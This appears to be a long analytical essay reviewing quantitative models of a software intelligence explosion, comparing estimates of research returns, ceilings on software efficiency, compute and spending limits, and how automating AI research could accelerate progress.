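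The feedback loop adds little in this run. The eightfold speed-up at the start is an assumption, and the pace then rises by only another 17 per cent before falling. If software progress stayed eight times as fast for a year, it would complete 32 doublings, compared with 26 in this run. The central case is closer to a sudden jump in speed that gradually fades than to the runaway growth in the toy model.

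### What the ceiling decides

For their main results, Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from its range. They measure the simulated progress in years of overall AI progress at recent rates, and assume that software has contributed half of that overall progress.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it fits into a year | Chance that it fits into four months |
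|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They advise readers to trust at most one significant figure. They tested the speed-up, $r$ and the ceiling separately. Doubling the initial speed-up made the whole explosion happen twice as fast, while a more distant ceiling let software accelerate for longer and level off higher. The next table applies their rule to the ends of each range, with all other inputs at their central values.

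| Input | Doublings in the first year | Doublings in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All central values | 26 | 36 |
| Initial speed-up of 2 or 32 | 8 or 33 | 32 or 38 |
| Ceiling at 24 or 64 doublings | 19 or 30 | 23 or 47 |
| Starting $r$ of 0.4 or 3.6 | 7 or 44 | 13 or 44 |

The initial speed-up mostly determines how much software improves in the first year and has little effect on the ten-year total. The ceiling matters more for the total, although it changes even the first-year result by 11 doublings. The starting value of $r$ affects both the first year and the total. When $r$ starts at 3.6, software reaches the ceiling in about three and a half months, so almost everything that follows depends on the ceiling's position. When $r$ starts at 0.4, software is still far below the ceiling after ten years, but it doubles seven times in the first year, compared with four at the recent pace.

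The chance of very large gains is especially sensitive to the assumptions. In a variant where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17 to 32 per cent. The variant begins earlier, when more easy improvements remain, so Davidson and Houlden raise the central starting $r$ to 1.7 and the central ceiling to 14 years of progress. They think these changes explain the increase.

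The paper's units are also inconsistent. If software doubles every three months and contributes half of all progress, ten years of overall progress requires 80 doublings of software. But the paper converts the distance to the ceiling at four doublings a year, so even the most distant ceiling, at 16 years, is only 64 doublings away. That would make a ten-year gain impossible, so the published 18 per cent must be based on a different conversion. Using eight doublings a year would make the units consistent and put the central ceiling 88 doublings away. The first year of the central run would then contain 35 doublings instead of 26, or 4.4 years of overall progress instead of 3.3. Three years of progress could still fit into one, but the run above probably understates the central case.

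### The need to retrain

A further objection is that developers have to train each new generation of AI from scratch. If training always took 100 days, the central run would go through almost ten doublings before the first new model was ready.

Davidson replies in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He argues that progress would still accelerate, though more slowly, if developers used only part of their efficiency gains to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut each run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model.

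Retraining slows an explosion more when the first training run is longer. In Davidson's spreadsheet model, if the first run lasts 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, and more than ten months in total unless the other inputs are extreme. If the first run lasts 30 days, retraining makes the explosion take about twice as long, and usually more than seven months in total.

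Davidson and Houlden found a much smaller effect when they added retraining to their simulation. None of their headline probabilities changed by more than two percentage points. They assume that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, and that each halving uses up one doubling of software. If the pace would double after every five doublings of software without retraining, it doubles after every six with it.

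Retraining has a small effect for two reasons. First, Davidson and Houlden had already allowed for training time when they chose the initial speed-up, so the variant tests only whether retraining slows the acceleration after that. Second, the central run accelerates only slightly even without retraining. Each doubling at first takes 96.6 per cent as long as the one before, compared with 96.8 per cent with retraining.

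The spreadsheet model gives larger delays than the simpler theory because it starts with long training runs when progress is already fast, whereas the theory assumes that developers have been shortening their runs all along. The size of the delay therefore depends heavily on how long training takes when AI first does all the research. Davidson's two cases, 30 and 100 days, are examples rather than forecasts of that training time.

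Faster explosions also require much shorter training. In the central case, training time has to fall by only about a seventh. With a starting $r$ of 3.6, the pace of progress rises about nineteenfold even after allowing for retraining, so a training run that took 100 days at the start would have to take just over five days. If developers cannot shorten training that much, the fastest simulated explosions become impossible, but the central case barely changes.

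## Measuring whether the AI research loop sustains itself

Forethought's simulation begins when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company, which no company has achieved. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself, while people still do much of the work. If the loop is too weak, progress slows once companies stop adding chips and staff, and a missing or distant ceiling makes little difference. If the loop is strong enough and stays so, nothing in a model without a ceiling stops the acceleration.

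They call the strong case self-sustaining acceleration. It corresponds to $p$ above 1 in the simple power law, with training compute, staff and all other outside inputs held fixed.

### Three links in the loop

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. An elasticity measures the strength of each link: the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. The loop sustains itself if the product of the three is greater than 1:

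$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The ratio $g_A/g_R$ is the returns to research, $r$. Research effort here means staff, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year.

For capability, $C$, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Doubling training compute has raised the score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. (In the formula, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is 6.5, because they define $C$ as the exponential of the score.)

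That leaves $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, the extra research effort that comes from a more capable model. There is almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. If doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, those points have to double research effort, which requires about 15 per cent more effort per point, or nearly 17 per cent with compounding. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

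The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, before studies had shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which makes the product of the three elasticities about 0.56.

Even at 0.56, the loop would eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow 2.3 times as fast as it would otherwise, provided outside inputs kept growing steadily.

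### How firm the 9 per cent is

Cunningham and colleagues describe the calculation as very rough. The next table changes one input at a time and includes compounding. The first three alternatives come from studies they cite, and the last is hypothetical.

| Input changed | Calibration | Alternative | Effort needed per point | Effort gained per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 17% | 9% |
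| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 10-fold | 8% | 9% |
| Increase in staff productivity | 4-fold | 2-fold | 17% | 4% |
| Share of research effort that becomes more productive | All | One third | 17% | 3% |
| Part of the 16 points that produced the gain | All 16 | The last 8 | 17% | 19% |

Two of the four changes push the loop past the threshold. The tenfold estimate covers all the algorithms used to build a model, while the threefold estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage of training. The last row matters because the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the gain from each point has probably been rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

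The fourfold figure probably overstates the gain. It comes from the staff's own estimates, and a survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure also measures how much faster people work, and people's work is only part of research. The one-third row is based on a study that put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. Anthropic also published its staff survey alongside a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the fourfold gain and the 16 points may not cover quite the same step.

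A second way to estimate $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, which doesn't require surveys, is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by $\gamma$, which measures how far one more capable model can replace many copies of a weaker one. A 2023 study implies that $\gamma$ is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, the loop would sustain itself only if more than half of all research spending went on running AI researchers, and even the whole budget would not quite be enough if $\gamma$ were 0.15. But the study is old, its value for $\gamma$ combines results from different tasks, and no company publishes the spending share.

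### What the laboratories report

In 2026, AI companies published several measurements of AI's role in their research. The following figures were collected by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Company | Measurement | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code written by AI | From a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
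| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | About 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August |
| Anthropic | How often Claude chooses a better next research step than people do | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run AI for coding | 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

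These figures all rose quickly, but none of them measures research speed. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI also speeds up the work that people still lead, so the true speedup could be higher, but we can't work out how much higher from the 26 per cent figure.

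OpenAI's hundredfold rise is a rise in spending on an input. It suggests that the company finds AI useful for research, but research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If growth in algorithmic efficiency has not sped up to match, the returns to research have fallen below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

METR ran a more direct test on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human work on this task costs about \$2,500 for each 1 per cent speed-up. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress largely stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues see this as evidence that agents quickly use up the easy improvements. However, the test covers a single small task, and the published curve for the agents comes from one run.

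### Growth spurts

Even if the product of elasticities rose above 1, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce "growth spurts", or temporary accelerations.

One reason is that weak links also exist within a single training run. Suppose training requires two processes that each initially use half of the total compute, and AI improves only one of them. At the start, a 1 per cent gain in that process's efficiency raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. Once the process is nine times as efficient, a 1 per cent gain raises overall efficiency by only 0.1 per cent.

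A component may also have little room for improvement. For instance, a kernel, a routine that carries out basic calculations on a chip, can at most double in speed if it already uses the chip at 50 per cent efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. But the fastest early gains may come in components that are easy to test, such as the code that runs a finished model, and those gains could end soon.

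Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows how a spurt ends when the whole field has a limit. His model has a "reproduction number", like that of an epidemic:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{g}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\beta}{X-x}$$

Here $x$ is capability on a logarithmic scale, and $X$ is the limit of the current approach to AI. The numerator $g$ measures how much a gain in capability raises research productivity, while $\sigma$ measures how quickly further gains become harder. If $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one. As $x$ approaches $X$, $\sigma$ goes to infinity and $\mathcal{R}$ falls to zero, provided that $g$ stays finite.

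With Burtsev's reference values of $\beta = 2$ and $X = 1$, and with $g$ fixed at 4, $\mathcal{R}$ is 2 at the start, 1 halfway to the limit and 0.4 when $x$ reaches 0.8. Self-amplification therefore ends halfway to the limit. Burtsev does not present $X$ as a final ceiling, and a new architecture could raise it.

We cannot infer from the speed of progress whether $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, because more money or staff makes everything in this model happen faster without changing $\mathcal{R}$. Measurements at a single company could also miss part of the loop. As with the software and revenue loops, two companies can pass the threshold together when neither does alone. If each has an internal reproduction number of 0.7 and gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries, the pair has a combined number of 1.1.

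### Algorithms that pay off only at larger scale

The software models assume that a better algorithm is equally useful with any amount of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence against this from a study in which pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Part of the apparent improvement in software therefore comes from having more chips.

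They illustrate the consequence with an extreme case, in which capability depends on algorithms $A$ and training compute $T$ as follows:

$$C = \min(A,T)\times T$$

With $T$ fixed at 100, improving algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Further improvements add nothing, because there isn't enough computing power to use them. This ceiling follows from the equation and rises with the supply of chips. Ten times as much computing power raises it a hundredfold.

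Another possible explanation for the evidence is that developers found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected ever larger runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers or AI systems might look for algorithms that work better in small runs, as university laboratories already do. In that case, the past bias towards large scale would be weak evidence about whether a software explosion could happen on fixed hardware.

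### Whether more labour can replace experiments

The supply of chips could also limit the loop by limiting experiments. AI might provide millions of researchers, but testing their ideas would still require computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other.

Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages in this period. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. If companies kept the ratio almost constant, the inputs are hard to substitute. The equation they fit is

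$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant}+\sigma\ln\frac{w}{c}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ is the wage and $c$ is the price of computing power. The coefficient $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, not to be confused with $\sigma$ in Burtsev's model.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour is 2.58. If wages doubled relative to the price of computing power, companies would use about six times as much computing power per employee. At that elasticity, labour can make up for scarce chips, and a software explosion requires only that $r$ exceed 1.

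The second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. It assumes that the computing power needed for a useful experiment grows with the size of the largest models, so a company that has ten times as many chips but trains models ten times as large can run no more experiments than before. Under this assumption, the price of each experiment has risen faster than wages, and the estimate of $\sigma$ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

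In that case, research effort has a ceiling while the supply of chips is fixed. Progress could accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced. But then a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

We can't tell from the data which of the two versions is right. No company in the sample published its research compute, so the paper assumes that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that ratio would not change the estimates, but a change in the ratio over time would. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the almost perfect fit of that version (an $R^2$ of 0.98) is partly a result of the assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for 2024, in which final training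 runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute and experiments took the rest.

The favourable result is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. A different way of calculating the price of computing power lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, although they say the estimates are qualitatively similar in all their checks. A value below 1 means that scarce chips would eventually limit research, but 0.89 is too close to 1 to be conclusive.

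Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

The models so far treat many copies of a weak AI system as a substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year students would match Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research AI does per chip on tasks it can already perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Both depend on the level of AI technology $A$:

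$$\text{efficiency} = cA^{\eta}, \qquad \text{human-only share of tasks} = A^{-\mu}$$

An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the same number of chips has to be spread across them.

The conditions can be written as two returns, each of which must be above 1:

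$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Efficiency returns, $r_E$, are the growth rate of efficiency ($g_\nu = 0.92$ a year) divided by that of research staff ($g_R = 0.86$). The result is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli estimates capability returns, $r_C$, from METR's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate $g_h$ of 1.93, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software ($s$). He also estimates how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths, using a parameter $k$. At his value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The substitution elasticity between tasks, $\sigma$, is 0.61. These inputs give capability returns of 3.45, with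 an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

He draws the inputs at random 200,000 times. Efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56 per cent of the draws, capability returns in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 per cent.

The growth rate of efficiency alone accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Its value of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that disagree widely. The estimate with the most weight, 1.17, is based on the prices of openly available models and would give efficiency returns of 1.36. The lowest, 0.09, comes from a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 and found that only about 2.6-fold of it did not depend on scale. If only the gains that don't depend on scale remained available on fixed hardware, efficiency returns would be about 0.1.

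The capability estimate is less reliable than its distance from the threshold suggests. The value of $k$ depends on 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers $k$ to 0.52 and reduces the estimate of capability returns to about 1.4.

### What the missing ceiling does to the 49 per cent

Tadepalli's model has no ceiling because its two power laws hold at every level of technology. A 1 per cent improvement in technology raises efficiency by a fixed percentage, however good the software already is. The share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero, with no group of tasks that AI cannot learn. He defines an explosion by what happens as $A$ goes to infinity, and proves that in this model this is equivalent to a finite-time singularity.

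The 49 per cent figure therefore depends on the current returns lasting for ever. With any ceiling on efficiency, however distant, no draws would meet his definition. He warns against reading the figure as a probability for a different reason, which is that he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence.

A draw can also count as an explosion even if progress barely accelerates. With returns of 1.07, efficiency has to improve at least 40,000-fold before the growth rate doubles. Tadepalli suggests that regulators could rule out an explosion by holding efficiency returns at or below 1, which would mean lowering them by about 6 per cent in his baseline. This would remove the singularity in the model but hardly change the pace of progress over the first several-thousandfold improvement in efficiency.

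Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, returns fall steadily as software approaches a ceiling, which is 44 doublings away in their central case. Returns that start at 1.07 would then drop below 1 after three doublings, when software is eight times as efficient as at the start. Returns would have to start above 2 for progress to still be accelerating halfway to the ceiling. Judging by the published interval, only about one in 25 of these draws starts that high.

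### Why the two estimates differ

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, while Tadepalli finds an explosion in about half of his draws. Their figures for the returns to research are similar, at 1 in one paper and 1.07 in the other. Their conclusions differ because they use different values for how strongly research effort responds to better software.

Cunningham and colleagues measure that response today, when people still limit much of the work. By their figures, a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only 0.56 per cent. Tadepalli calculates the response in the distant future. If capability keeps up, AI will eventually provide almost all the research labour, and a 1 per cent gain in efficiency will then raise research effort by 1 per cent.

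Both results can therefore be correct. Suppose AI provides a fifth of research labour in Tadepalli's model and can easily swap tasks with people. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then raises total effort by 0.2 per cent, and the effective return is 0.21 instead of 1.07. If chips and staff stopped growing at that point, progress would slow down at first, even in a draw that ends in an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues include computing power for experiments and expect the loop to weaken if computing power becomes scarce. But Tadepalli leaves it out and says his model covers only how AI labour contributes to an explosion. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, both of Tadepalli's conditions could hold without an explosion.

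### A tenfold pace within 17 months

Chan and colleagues consider four frictions that could stop a software explosion: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a fixed time. The 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They judge that automation could overcome these frictions, but call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

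They expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. In coding and mathematics, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Progress in biology may depend on slow and costly experiments. They found no direct evidence about steps that take a fixed amount of time, mainly training runs of three months or more.

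Research labour would be plentiful once AI matched expert researchers. OpenAI can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of research tasks, AI used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. At that rate, OpenAI could match the daily work of 20 million researchers, though this estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

Chan and colleagues use the research equation without a ceiling to show what could follow from full automation. They average earlier estimates for three areas of AI to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so $r$ is about 1.39. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. In the same equation, software quality becomes infinite less than two months later.

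The value of $\lambda$ is above the usual range of 0 to 1. With $\lambda$ set to 1 and $r$ unchanged, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that physical and computational limits must eventually push $r$ below 1, but the 17-month calculation leaves this out. Davidson and Houlden's rule can again be used to add these limits. With $\lambda$ back at 1.40 and their median ceiling at 88 doublings, its distance in consistent units, progress reaches ten times its starting pace after about 18 and a half months, only six weeks later than in the calculation without limits. With the ceiling at the published 44 doublings, progress never reaches that pace. It peaks at about seven times its starting pace after 21 months, then slows.

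## Compute scaling and the limits of money, power and chips

The software models hold the stock of chips fixed, but that stock has grown quickly for a decade, and many forecasts of AI progress extend its growth. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) combine three trends. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, they make effective compute grow about elevenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold, which is still a ten-billion-fold increase in a decade.

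This calculation has no feedback, since each trend continues at its own percentage rate regardless of what AI can do by then. The forecast therefore grows exponentially, without bound but never reaching infinity. It does face a limit that the software models don't include, because spending on chips can't exceed world output.

That limit is fairly close. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about \$725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit \$725 billion in 2026* from Tom's Hardware (2026). World output is about \$110 trillion a year, according to *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year, it would pass a tenth of that output in less than five years and all of it in just under nine. Amazon has since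 raised its plan to about \$220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend \$220 billion this year* (2026), but even a total that was a tenth higher would bring the nine-year date forward by only two months. With the 2.5-fold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues use, spending would pass world output in five and a half years.

If spending stopped growing but chips and algorithms kept improving at their recent rates, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year. A limit on spending would therefore slow the growth of effective compute but not stop it.

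### Whether AI can pay for its own chips

One reply is that revenue from AI will pay for more computing power. In Cunningham and colleagues' theory, higher output finances more computing power and data, which eases the bottlenecks. But they also warn that limits on power, capital or economic growth could hold back the supply of chips.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated that AI that could automate a fifth of cognitive tasks would be worth roughly \$10 trillion a year, because workers earn about half of world output. That is almost 14 times what the four companies planned to invest in 2026. But at 77 per cent annual growth, their spending would reach \$10 trillion in less than five years.

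The investment is some evidence for the reply. In 2023 Davidson cited valuations of the whole AI market at \$10 billion to \$100 billion. Three years later, four companies planned to invest more than \$700 billion in one year, although not all of it in AI. They evidently expect large revenues, but their spending does not show that the revenues will arrive.

Higher output also raises the limit on spending, but the resulting delay is modest. If world output grew by 20 per cent a year, the companies' spending would pass it in 13 years instead of nine. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's study, calculates that unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same. A fourfold rise would delay the point at which spending reaches the limit by less than two and a half years. Revenue can prolong the spending trend,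 but eventually spending growth must slow to the economy's rate or the economy must grow as fast as spending.

### Power, chips, data and latency

Physical limits could slow the trend before money does. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. The last column below shows when the largest run would reach that size if it used $5\times10^{25}$ operations at the start of 2025, as in GATE, and grew fourfold a year.

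| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030, in operations | When the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | about $2\times10^{29}$ | End of 2030 |
| Chip production | about $9\times10^{29}$ | Early 2032 |
| Training data | about $2\times10^{30}$ | Mid-2032 |
| Latency, the time signals need to pass through the system | about $3\times10^{31}$ | Mid-2034 |

By these estimates, the trend can just about continue to 2030, with power as the tightest constraint. A fourfold error in any row moves its date by only one year, because the trend is exponential and the limit is fixed. The estimates are for what industry could build by 2030, so later limits could be higher.

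Latency may matter sooner than the table suggests. *GATE* cites a study by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph that found that moving data between chips could severely limit training somewhere between $10^{28}$ and $10^{31}$ operations. The trend would reach the lower figure in late 2028. Adding chips would not speed up steps that must happen one after another.

OpenAI's own plans also suggest that growth in computing power will slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts the company's spending projections, reported in the press in September 2025, into computing power. In these estimates, computing power grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Genewein and colleagues (2026) still thought that progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, with AI learning from its own attempts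 if data runs short.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to combine compute trends with the research loop. It estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them. Davidson guessed that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute in the largest training run, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. Because the required increase is finite, the model produces an estimate whether or not growth would later become infinite.

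It contains several limits:

- **Share of chips.** A developer can enlarge its biggest training run by using a larger share of the world's AI chips, but only until that share can rise no further. In a simplified version of the model, effective compute in the largest run grows fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold after that.
- **Hardware.** Computing power per dollar has a ceiling, which Davidson estimated from the physical limits on a chip's energy efficiency and the cost of energy.
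- **Software.** Davidson used the same comparison with the human brain that he and Houlden later used. Here it started from his median estimate of $10^{36}$ operations to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks with 2020 algorithms.
- **Physical inputs.** The fourfold limit on output applies here, since no amount of thinking replaces the materials of a house.

In the simplified version, the 10,000-fold climb takes eight years. It would take less than six without the first limit, which eventually stops the share of chips from rising.

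When Davidson modelled investment in more detail and added other bottlenecks, the eight years became 12. Adding feedback, by letting AI automate part of the research and the wider economy, had a larger effect and cut the 12 years to five. He then drew the inputs at random, which gave a median of three years, with a tenth of the results below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The shortest results came mainly from cases where the climb was small and the largest run still used only a small share of the world's chips, so a developer could cover most of the climb just by spending more. In some of these cases, AI had also automated much of the research by then.

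Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone repeat the calculation with other inputs. Some of the original inputs now look slow. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same increase would take four years even without help from AI.

### The caps in GATE

GATE models a larger loop, in which more effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises world output and pays for further investment. An imaginary planner divides that output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software, choosing the split that gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

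The model has the following limits. Multiples are relative to the start of 2025.

| Limit | Default | Range | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | World output | None | Accounting |
| Computing power per dollar | 100,000 times | 1,000 to 10 million times | Energy efficiency of the best possible conventional chips, with electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour |
| Software efficiency | 10,000 times | 50 to 100 million times | Rough comparisons, including progress since 2014 |
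| Usable computing power | $2\times10^{38}$ operations a year | $8.6\times10^{34}$ to $5\times10^{41}$ | Waste heat |
| Tasks AI can do | All | None | Assumption |
| Cost of adding chips quickly | Rises with the fourth power | Third to fifth power | Slow, complex supply chain |
| Chips lost each year | 30% | Fixed | Failures in one supercomputer |
| Land and natural resources | No effect | Up to 0.3 in the production equation | Optional limit |

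Some of these values are weakly supported. A comparison with image recognition suggests that software could improve $10^{10}$-fold, and one with the human brain suggests $10^{12}$-fold. The default follows a third argument, that algorithms have improved about 10,000-fold since 2014 and could plausibly do so again. The table of inputs gives the default as 10,000, but the accompanying text gives 100,000. The hardware ceiling starts from a chip's speed with 16-bit numbers but applies an energy limit for 4-bit numbers, which take much less energy. With 16-bit numbers throughout, the ceiling would be roughly a tenth as high.

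In GATE, progress slows long before it reaches its cap, because the model applies the logarithmic slowing factor described earlier, $1-\log A/\log K$, to both software and hardware. With a cap of 10,000, software improves at half its uncapped rate once it has become 100 times as efficient. The next table shows the effect of raising or removing the software cap. It assumes that research spending rises just fast enough to keep the uncapped growth rate at GATE's starting value of 70 per cent a year.

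| Ceiling on software efficiency | Years to a 100-fold gain | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | never | never |
| 10,000 times | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| 100,000 times | 8.4 | 15.1 |
| 100 million times | 7.6 | 12.4 |
| None | 6.6 | 9.9 |

Removing the default cap almost halves the time needed for a thousandfold gain, even though that gain is only a tenth of the cap. This follows from the logarithmic rule, for which GATE offers no evidence. In the full model, the effect would also depend on how the planner changed its investment.

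The heat limit is much less important in the short term. If the world's annual purchases of computing power kept growing 3.75-fold a year, the product of the hardware and spending trends, usable computing power would take about 18 years to approach the heat limit, and spending would exceed world output long before then.

The cost of adding chips quickly can hold growth back from the start. With the default values, chips cost ten times their ordinary price when bought at a rate that would double the stock in a year, and 39 times at twice that rate. When growth is already fast, spending 16 times as much only about doubles the speed of expansion. The equation allows any rate of growth, but a planner with a limited budget will not choose the highest ones. GATE bases the fourth power on a general judgement that factories and specialised equipment are hard to multiply. A sample of 635 construction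 projects, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of building to production, supports only the equation's two-year timescale.

The most consequential limit on growth in GATE is the simplifying assumption that technology outside AI stays constant, so AI can replace workers but cannot invent a better turbine or drug. According to the model's documentation, letting AI improve general technology would often produce hyperbolic growth. Consumption could then become infinite, and the model's planner would be unable to compare one plan with another. To make the problem solvable again, the modellers would probably have to add limits on energy, heat and raw materials. Growth in GATE therefore levels off at a steady rate after full automation partly because the modellers needed a problem they could solve. They acknowledge that holding other technology constant may make the economic forecasts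 much too low.

### A floor under the loss

Even an unlimited supply of chips might run into a limit in what AI can learn from them. During training, developers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula

$$\text{loss} = E+\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

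where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the research equation.) Larger models shrink the second term and more data shrinks the third, but neither changes $E$. Many sentences can continue in several sensible ways, so even a perfect predictor would often be surprised. The published fit has $E = 1.69$, $a = 406$, $b = 411$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

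A lower bound on loss does not necessarily limit how useful a system can become. Suppose a task has many steps and the system fails if it makes one mistake. With a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. With a 0.1 per cent chance, it has an even chance of completing 693. Although the error rate cannot fall below zero, the length of task that the system can complete rises without limit as the rate approaches zero.

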